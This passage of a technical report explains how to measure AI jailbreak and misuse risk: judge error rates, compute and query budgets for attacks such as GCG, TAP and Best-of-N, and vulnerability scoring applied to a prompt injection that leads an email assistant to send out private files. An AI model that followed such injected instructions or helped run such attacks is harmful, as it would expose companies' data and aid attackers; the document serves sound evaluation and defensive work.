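A test can also go wrong by including requests that aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, models answered between 31 and 52 percent of them, and up to 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence of how easily the models do harm.

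Someone also has to decide whether each response is harmful. Most testers use a language model as the judge, because people are too slow to read thousands of responses. Suppose that the true success rate is a, and that the judge flags a share h of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. The reported rate will on average be

h × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The judge catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful responses and flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.46. For the second model, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, so the reported rate is 0.60. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

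The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a set of rules as the judge, their jailbreak succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,000 responses by hand to measure judges' errors. The table applies the error rates of three of those judges to a common harm and a rare one.

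| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 50% | Reported rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 18% | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 42% | 3% | 31% | 4% |
| Boreiko and colleagues' own | 6% | 10% | 52% | 11% |

Of these judges, the third is the most accurate when the harm is common but the least accurate when it is rare, and over 90 percent of its apparent successes would then be false alarms. A tester who knows h and f for the model under test can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by h − f.

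False alarms become a much larger problem when an attack stops at the first success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge independently flags 4 percent of its answers as harmful. With 50 attempts per request, the measured success rate will be 87 percent. The same effect may have inflated the 0.83 from repeated sampling. A tester can avoid this by having a person read each response the judge flags, and resuming the attack if the judge was wrong.

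### Limits on computing power and strange text

Some jailbreaks add long strings of gibberish to a request, and some need a lot of computing power. Boreiko and colleagues proposed a threat model that limits both, much as researchers limit how far an attack may change an image. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. An attack breaks their limit if the pairs in any stretch of eight tokens are too rare on average. They set this limit so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass. For computing power, they recorded how many arithmetic operations each attack needed.

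The 2024 workshop abstract, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reported that even the best attacks struggled to succeed more than 40 percent of the time, and concluded that models were safer than people had believed. In the version published in 2025, the best attack succeeded an average of 82 percent of the time across ten models, compared with 89 percent without the limit on strange text. The choice of models may explain part of the increase. But Boreiko and colleagues also say that their first adaptations of this attack were weaker, and that they improved it after talking to its inventors. A realistic limit can make a model look safe only because nobody has yet worked out how to attack within it.

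The limit is realistic only if providers would accept its side effects. A stricter version kept the best attack's success rate to about 25 percent on Llama 2 7B, but it would reject 5 percent of ordinary text, which most providers would be reluctant to do. Even the lenient version rejected 69 percent of test requests translated into Finnish and 29 percent of those translated into German.

Newer work keeps the budget but drops the limit on strange text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots attack success against computation and measures how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of all requests. It compares this amount to a cipher's "work factor", the effort needed to break the cipher. The table gives the results for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

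| Attack | Smallest model (0.5B) | Largest model (7B) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model takes much more computing power to attack with GCG, but an attacker would simply use the templates, so a defender should look at the working attack that needs the least computing power. Even Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took only three to ten hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or between one and three minutes per request, which would hardly limit even an amateur.

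For a closed model, the number of messages is a more serious constraint, since each one risks a ban. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 jailbreaks the same maximum number of calls to the target model and counted every call, including refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, which attack did better depended on the budget.

| Attack | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
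| TAP, which uses a second model to improve its prompts | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N, which alters the request at random | 43.5% | 96.0% |

TAP is a greater concern for a defender who expects attackers to lose their accounts after five suspicious messages, while Best-of-N is a greater concern for one protecting a downloadable model. He et al. count calls to the attacker's own model separately, which makes sense because an attacker can run a model at home all night without anyone noticing. Their count leaves out the price of calls and the labour of writing templates by hand, and they tested only single messages, not conversations. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success against the number of tokens per query, which captures some of the price, but it lets each attack keep its original budget.

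### Whether a success would help the attacker

A judge may count an answer as harmful even though it's useless. In one of the political examples, a user asked for persuasive scripts for calling voters. Llama 3 produced a script with blanks for the candidate's name and office and a question about what was on the voter's mind. Someone counting refusals would record a successful attack, but no campaign would gain much from the script.

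He and colleagues address this by also scoring the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. With 20 calls against Claude Sonnet 4.6, their own jailbreak, ReCode, succeeded on 46 percent of requests and TAP on 43 percent. TAP scored 0.58 on quality and ReCode 0.46. The quality score includes answers that fell short of full success, so TAP may have gotten more partial help from the model. An attacker might therefore prefer TAP despite its lower success rate.

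GPT-4o assigned these scores, and it can assess whether instructions are specific more easily than whether they work, so confident, detailed instructions could score highly even if they were wrong. This is less of a problem for software, where a tester can run the result. In Anthropic's Firefox test, an exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file it shouldn't have been able to reach and also failed on the repaired version of the program. Testers can't safely check instructions for a weapon this way, so they need experts to review a sample of the answers, or a trial with harmless materials, like the one Active Site ran.

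The share of successes that are useful, u, belongs in the cost calculation:

expected cost of a useful success = c / (p × u).

If a success costs $250 and one in five is useful, a useful one costs $1,250 on average. This assumes the attacker can recognise a useful answer immediately. A novice who has to try out each set of instructions will also spend money and time on the four useless ones.

### How much a few runs can establish

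A test with no successes doesn't show that p is zero. To find the largest p that is still plausible, a tester can ask which p would produce n failures in a row only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, this gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, or about 10 percent after 30 runs without a success. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000 such runs.

The same reasoning applies when every run succeeds. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy. Setting p¹² = 0.05 gives p = 0.78, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is at least 78 percent.

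Small decisions about which runs to count can change such a limit. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give a lower limit of 76 percent if the run cut short by an infrastructure fault is excluded, and 66 percent if it counts as a failure. Excluding it is reasonable here because the fault was unrelated to the attack, but a tester should decide how to treat such runs before seeing the results.

Mixed results are even less precise. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

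All these limits apply only to further runs on the same network, because all 12 runs were on Zero Energy. If AISI had instead run the model once on each of 12 hardened networks typical of their kind, and it had taken over all of them, the 78 percent limit would apply to networks of that kind. For the same reason, a jailbreak tester usually learns more from adding new requests than from repeating old ones.

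Testers can also save money by concentrating runs where they are most informative. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Whatever tool they use, testers need to set the stopping rule in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops when the result looks good will tend to report a rate biased toward the conclusion they want.

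### A reporting template

AISI's results for The Last Ones are a good example to follow. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens spent, with a shaded band for the best and worst runs at each budget. It also marks where the number of runs falls, since some models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Readers can find the budget of the attacker they're worried about and see how far each model got.

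A report on any attack can accompany such a plot with these entries.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The threat model, and the version of the AI model the attacker has |
| Goals | How many requests or targets there were, how the tester chose them, and how many an expert considers harmful |
| Attempt | What begins and ends an attempt, and whether refusals count |
| Success | Who or what judges it, with error rates for each model and attack |
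| Combining attempts | Whether success means one attempt, any of K attempts or the best of several methods |
| Usefulness | The share of successes that would help the attacker, and who checked |
| Costs included | Usage fees, accounts, labour, setup and failed attempts, each on its own line |
| Costs left out | Everything else the attacker would have to pay for |
| Runs | The number at each budget, and how the tester counted runs that ended early |
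| Stopping rule | When the tester decided to stop, and whether they set the rule in advance |

This invented example shows the kind of numbers behind the plot. A team tries a jailbreak on 200 requests at 5 cents per call and moves on from each request once the jailbreak succeeds.

| Calls allowed per request | Requests answered | Success rate (95% interval) | Total spent on calls | Spent per success |
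|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4% (2–8%) | $10 | $1.25 |
| 10 | 42 | 21% (16–27%) | $88 | $2.10 |
| 100 | 96 | 48% (41–55%) | $650 | $6.77 |

The team could truthfully report a success rate of 4, 21 or 48 percent. The middle row applies to an attacker who loses an account after ten calls, unless they can cheaply replace it. The 54 extra successes in the last row cost $562, or about $10 each, so the remaining requests are getting harder. But the success rate is still rising at 100 calls, so an attacker who can make more will probably do better than 48 percent.

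## Scoring the severity and likelihood of a finding

After a red team measures how often an attack works, someone has to decide how urgently to fix the underlying flaw. Computer security teams make this decision constantly, because the public list of known flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), had more than 318,000 entries by June 2026. They use separate tools to rate severity, estimate likelihood and decide how urgently to act.

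| Question | Tool | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the flaw? | Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A score from 0 to 10 |
| Will anyone exploit it soon? | Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | A probability for the next 30 days |
| Has anyone exploited it already? | Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) | Listed or not listed |
| What should we do about it? | Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | One of four priorities |

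### The parts of a CVSS score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit for teams that respond to security incidents. In version 3.1, an assessor picks a value for each of eight metrics, and the values for seven of them carry numerical weights.

| Metric | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity: whether success depends on things the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
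| Privileges required: what access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction: whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope: whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

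FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If an attack works only in one configuration, they should assume the target has it. This makes the score closer to the result of an upper-bound test than a representative one, so a red team that imitated a less informed attacker shouldn't lower the score for that reason.

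### A score worked by hand

If the damage stays within one security boundary, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives these formulas:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

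One example is a flaw that lets a stranger on the internet alter a program's data at will, but not read secret data or crash the program. The attack is simple and needs no account or help from a user.

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × (1 − 0.56) × 1] = 3.60

The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, or High. If the attacker has to touch the machine, the vector weight falls from 0.85 to 0.2 and exploitability falls to 0.91. The sum is then 4.51, which rounds up to 4.6, or Medium.

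Exploitability fell by a factor of more than four, but the score fell by only 39 percent because the formula adds exploitability to impact. Expected harm is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact, so it would fall in proportion to the likelihood. A flaw that scores 8 therefore isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

### The discount for a sticker

A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign could get the same 4.6 if the assessor treats it as a physical attack that corrupts the car's reading of the road. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the reasoning that physical attacks should score lower because fewer people can physically reach a device than can reach it over a network. That makes sense for a server in a locked room, but anyone walking past can reach a sign on a public road.

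"Physical" is also the wrong value on a strict reading. FIRST reserves it for attackers who touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. Here that component is the car's recognition system, and the attacker touches only the sign. The other values don't fit well either, since they describe networks and computer access. The nearest is probably "adjacent", which covers attacks from close by, such as over Bluetooth. Choosing it would raise the score to 6.5.

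Some discount is still reasonable, but for different reasons. A network attacker may be able to attack every copy of a product in one night, while a sticker affects only passing cars whose models it fools. The attacker also has to place the sticker in person and might be seen. Version 3.1 has no separate metric for the number of victims or the risk of being caught, so a tester should report both next to the score.

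The impact half of the score is a bigger problem, because corrupted data counts the same whether it ruins a photo album or sends a car through a junction. Version 4.0 lets the organisation that uses a product record a safety impact if the flaw could predictably cause major injuries or death. For the sticker, I expect that entry to matter more than the choice of attack vector.

### What version 4.0 changed

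FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. Several of its changes bear on attacks that work only sometimes or spread beyond the first system.

- **Complexity became two metrics.** Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to get around. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers other conditions, such as an attack that has to win a race against another process and may need several tries.
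- **User interaction has two levels.** It is passive if the victim only has to view a page, for example, and active if the victim has to do something deliberate, such as dismiss a warning.
- **Assessors rate damage twice.** They rate confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists this as the replacement for Scope.
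- **Labels show what went into a score.** CVSS-B uses only the base metrics. CVSS-BT adds evidence about existing exploits, CVSS-BE adds the user's own environment, and CVSS-BTE adds both.

CVSS 4.0 sorts combinations of metric values into groups called MacroVectors. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the scores are based on experts' comparisons of those groups, so they can't be worked out with a few multiplications. Many people still use the old version. For example, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses 3.1 because research and vulnerability databases had not fully adopted 4.0.

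### Predicting exploitation

EPSS estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, it is a machine-learning model trained on records of actual exploitation from security companies and other partners. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, words in the description, CVSS metrics, online discussion and any published exploit code. It produces new scores every day.

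Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing what to fix, using about 239,000 flaws and a month of exploitation records. The company maintains EPSS and sells support for it.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers exploited | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
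| Fix everything above an EPSS cut-off | 6% | 47% | Roughly the same |

The two rules give similar protection, but the first means fixing about 121,000 flaws and the second about 14,000. EPSS version 5, released in June 2026, is more accurate than version 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports scores of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1.

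Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, judged earlier versions of EPSS much less favourably. For each of the 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue, they looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month before the flaw was listed. Only 19.9 percent had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4 percent had no score.

This is weaker evidence against EPSS than it seems. If 100 flaws each have a 5 percent chance of exploitation, about five will be exploited, and 0.05 will have been the correct score for all five. Testing the scores requires checking whether attackers exploit about 5 percent of the flaws that score 0.05, but Koscinski and colleagues looked only at exploited flaws. EPSS also can't score a flaw before its publication. Among the flaws that had a score, the share that reached 0.5 rises to 26 percent. Still, the study shows that a company that waits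 for a score of 0.5 will usually act too late.

Cut-offs also need revising when the scoring model changes. Version 4 changed how many flaws each cut-off selected, which Empirical Security's *EPSS* attributes mainly to new data on malware. Because the model is trained on past attacks, it may at first underrate flaws that become worth exploiting only when AI makes exploits easier to write.

### The catalogue of known exploited flaws

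The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A listing is strong evidence, of a kind no laboratory test can provide, that a flaw is useful to real attackers.

A flaw's absence from the catalogue means much less than its presence. Empirical Security's partners see attackers exploit about 12,000 different flaws a month, roughly ten times the number in the whole catalogue when Koscinski and colleagues studied it. The catalogue also depends on the CVE list, which has gaps. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had reserved CVE numbers but no record in the list, so software that reads only the list misses all of them.

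### A decision tree in place of a score

SSVC is meant to help an organisation decide what to do, so it produces a priority instead of a number. In CISA's version, an assessor makes four judgements.

| Judgement | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, or active |
| Technical impact | Partial or total control of the software |
| Automatable | Yes or no, depending on whether an attacker can automate the steps up to and including exploitation |
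| Mission and well-being | Low, medium or high, depending on the organisation's work and the harm to the public |

The answers lead to one of four priorities. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

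Koscinski and colleagues applied the tree to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 of which were in the KEV catalogue. None of the 13 got the most urgent priority when mission and well-being was set to low, but all of them did when it was set to high. The researchers object that this answer mattered more than the fact of exploitation, but all 13 had the same answer for exploitation, so only the other answers could give them different priorities. The tree's designers also meant a hospital and a hobby website to get different results. Someone who knows the organisation therefore has to give the answer for mission and well-being, and an outside red team usually can't.

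### Objections to CVSS, and the replies

A common complaint is that companies treat the CVSS score as a measure of risk. FIRST replies that CVSS isn't meant to cover threats and exposure, and that users should add the threat and environmental metrics themselves. That is a fair defence of the design, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people use the scores, because the scores they see are nearly always base scores. NVD doesn't supply the other metrics. If a user leaves them blank in version 4.0, the calculation assumes the worst case, including that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

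Critics also object that the scores separate flaws poorly. In the Microsoft data, CVSS put 198 of the 600 flaws in its "top 20" because so many scores were tied. According to Trend Micro's *What Is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System)?*, FIRST itself identified the clustering of scores in the High and Critical ranges as a fault of version 3.1. Koscinski and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 exploited flaws scored 7 or more, but this is weaker evidence for CVSS because over half of all 600 flaws did too.

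Experts in healthcare and industrial systems have long argued that CVSS scores are misleading in their fields, as SecurityWeek reported when version 3.1 came out. FIRST responded by creating a standard way to add metrics for particular industries, and later added safety metrics in version 4.0.

Finally, assessors disagree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc* (2023) compares the values that a security company and the US government's analysts gave the same flaws. The values matched in 78.8 percent of cases. In one mismatch, the company judged that an attack required a user to do something, while the analysts found no sign of this in the description. For the flaw scored by hand above, this one disagreement would lower the score from 7.5 (High) to 6.5 (Medium).

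Koscinski and colleagues tested agreement between scoring systems, which is a different matter. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Every pair of systems scored between −0.01 and 0.03, and only five flaws appeared in all four of the top-100 lists the researchers compared. Much of this disagreement is expected, since a severe flaw may be unlikely to attract attackers. But it means that averaging the systems' scores makes little sense, and the researchers advise against it.

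### Scoring an attack on an email assistant

The prompt injection from the first section shows how well these tools work for AI. In that attack, an outsider's message directs a company's assistant to send back private files. The attacker works over the network and needs no account. If the attack is also simple, requires no action from a user and exposes confidential files, its CVSS 3.1 score is 7.5.

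Other assessors could defend different values. If someone has to ask the assistant to read the message, the score is 6.5. If the attack also counts as complex because it doesn't always work, the score is 5.3. If an assessor keeps the original values but treats the mailbox and the file store as separate security domains, the score is 8.6. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) has a similar spread, with scores from 5.9 to 9.3 for eight prompt injections that all have the same attack vector and privileges.

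Part of this problem is that attacks on AI systems don't succeed every time. CVSS version 3.1 defines low complexity as "repeatable success" without specifying how often an attack has to succeed. An injection that works 2 percent of the time will probably fail against one executive but succeed about ten times against 500 employees, and it gets the same score in both cases. The Attack Requirements metric in version 4.0 covers attacks that may need repeating, but a 2 percent attack and a 60 percent attack could still get the same value, so reports should include the measured success rate with the score.

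The harm depends on what the assistant can do. The injected message and exploitability values are the same throughout the table, and only the tools differ.

| Tools the assistant has | Worst result | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None; it only summarises messages | A misleading summary | 5.3 |
| It can search private files and send email | The files leave the company | 7.5 |
| It can also change and delete any file | Theft, corruption and loss of all files | 9.8 |

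Giving an assistant a new tool can raise a finding from Medium to Critical even if the model stays the same, so the finding needs a new score whenever the tools change.

Likelihood is even harder to score. EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover only flaws with a CVE record, and a weakness in one company's own assistant normally won't get one. Even with a record, there would be few past attacks to learn from, and attackers can reword an injection each time, which makes attempts hard to recognise and count. A lack of recorded attacks on the assistant is therefore not a reason to rate the likelihood as low.

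SSVC works better, because an assessor can answer its questions without a long record. A published demonstration counts as a proof of concept, and an injection that works without a click is probably automatable. But SSVC's priorities are deadlines for fixing a flaw, and there may be no patch that stops a model from following injected instructions. The company can instead remove one of the model's tools, or require a person to approve any email to an outside address. The red team should then repeat the attack to find out how much the change helped.

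### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, designed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for these cases. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current draft in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for features of the agent that could make an attack worse.

The assessor rates ten features as 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and self-modification. The calculation in OWASP's document is then

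uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if the flaw is under attack, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The ten ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. This brings the final score to 7.1, or High. OWASP sensibly concludes that when most of the score comes from the uplift, a company should restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because patching alone won't help much.

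The score is less convincing. This assistant has no relevant tools and the worst result is inaccurate answers, yet the score falls in the same band as those of far more damaging attacks. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP chose the examples as core risks and assumed weak protection, which partly explains the high scores, but a company whose findings all scored like these would learn little about what to fix first.

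Some features count twice. In the example of an agent that infects internal systems, the agent's connection to development tools raises the CVSS score because damage can spread. The same connection then raises the ratings for tools and for work with other agents. Unpredictability always raises the score. That is right if it makes protections unreliable or gives a patient attacker more chances, but it can also make an attack fail more often.

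A protection can affect the score very differently depending on where the assessor records it. Suppose the email assistant has a CVSS score of 7.0, its ratings add up to 6, and a working exploit exists. Its AIVSS score is 8.7. The company then requires a person to approve every action.

| How the assessor records the approval step | New score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0 | 8.5 |
| The mitigation factor falls from 1 to 0.67 | 5.9 |
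| Both | 5.7 |

Even if approval stopped every attack, the score couldn't fall below 5.7 unless the other ratings changed. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work. It also warns users not to average scores or treat small differences within a band as meaningful. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for AI agents.

No one seems to have published a test of whether two people who score the same agent with AIVSS get similar results. The ten ratings leave plenty of room for disagreement. If one assessor rates four features half a point higher than another does, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 and a working exploit will score about one point higher. A company could measure agreement with little effort by having two people score the same 20 findings separately, then calculating kappa for the severity bands. Until someone runs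 a larger test, a red team should publish the ratings behind each score so that readers can change the ones they dispute.

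## Estimating misuse risk and checking it against real attacks

A severity score can help a bank decide which flaw to fix first, but not how many more thefts to expect next year if criminals get a new AI model. For that, the bank needs to estimate expected harm. The formula is the one from the first section, except that SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, splits the yearly attempts into two factors:

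expected harm per year = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × harm per success.

A model's marginal risk is the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

Suppose 20 gangs each attack the hypothetical bank ten times a year and 5 percent of the 200 attempts succeed, so the bank suffers ten successful attacks a year. A red team then finds that a new model raises the chance of success to 8 percent. If nothing else changes, the bank will suffer 16 successful attacks a year, six more than before, but other assumptions give very different answers.

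| What the model changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 5% | 10 | – |
| Success rate | 200 | 8% | 16 | +6 |
| Number of attempts | 400 | 5% | 20 | +10 |
| Both | 400 | 8% | 32 | +22 |
| Success rate, but only two gangs can get the model | 200 | 5.3% on average | 10.6 | +0.6 |
| Success rate, but setting up the model halves the attempts | 100 | 8% | 8 | −2 |

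If attempts rise by more than 60 percent, the rise adds more attacks than the skill the red team measured. A model could cause such a rise without making any single attack better, for example by letting one person run several attacks at once. The extra attempts may come from gangs that have given up some other crime, in which case total harm rises by less than the bank's losses do.

An attack's chance of success usually depends on several stages. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting in, 40 percent of reaching the right machine, 50 percent of copying the data and 50 percent of getting paid, the attack succeeds 5 percent of the time. If a model raises the chance of reaching the right machine to 64 percent, a test of that stage alone would show a gain of 24 percentage points, but the attack's overall chance of success would rise by only 3 points, to 8 percent.

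A gain also matters less where the attacker has an alternative. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the chance of getting into a network by either phishing or a software flaw as

1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by a flaw).

If phishing works 40 percent of the time and exploiting flaws works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 46 percent of the time. Doubling the success rate for flaws to 20 percent raises this only to 52 percent.

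### The expensive parts of an attack

Google DeepMind's framework is designed to identify the stages of an attack that AI could make much cheaper. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that high costs have kept most criminals from carrying out complex attacks, and that the main danger is a sudden fall in those costs. They analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven kinds of attack to track, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

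To find out which phases of an attack cost the most, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the working days and money that a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total cost. The last column below is calculated from their figures. If a phase that takes a share s of the cost became free, the same budget would buy 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks.

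| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Attacks for the same budget if it were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 | 1.24 times |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code or message) | 36% | 9 | 1.56 times |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 | 1.09 times |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 | 1.11 times |
| Installation | 3% | 2 | 1.03 times |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 | 1.07 times |
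| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 | 1.21 times |

Even a model that did all the weaponization for free wouldn't double the number of attacks a gang could afford. To cut the cost of an attack to a tenth, it would have to help with nearly every phase. Lack of skill can also prevent an attack. If a gang can't get an exploit written however much it spends, a model that supplies the missing skill makes the attack possible.

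The shares are rough because only one or two experts initially estimated the cost of each attack. The researchers also chose attacks for their exceptional impact, so the figures may not describe ordinary crime. A gang that pays its members far less than Google does would also spend a larger share of its money on equipment.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded most often at operational security (40 percent), which includes avoiding detection and attribution, and least often at exploiting flaws (6 percent). Those scores are now far out of date, but the method is still useful because it directs testers to the phases where help would save an attacker the most time and money. Solve rates don't measure those savings, though. To do that, testers would have to compare the time and money each phase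 takes with and without the model.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

SaferAI asked experts to use an AI model's test score to estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack, in which a criminal group that has already deceived an employee of a large company tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25 percent chance of success without AI.

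The experts saw five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance that the malware step would succeed if that was the hardest puzzle the group's model could solve. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

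The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve practically all of Cybench. They worked in two groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three people who answered in one group settled on 55 to 60 percent, and the two in the other on 33 percent. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a lot. The second group thought that puzzles leave out the complications of real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

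Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. Members of a group had also heard each other's reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The disagreement between the groups is more useful because it suggests that researchers should test whether people who get a puzzle-solving model produce better malware.

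### Nine scenarios and a very wide range

SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers whole attacks in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

1. The researchers estimated the four factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and expert review.
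2. They divided each attack into tactics, such as getting in and moving between machines, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one.
3. Experts estimated how each factor would change as models solved harder benchmark tasks. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between.
4. A computer repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of yearly losses.

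Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

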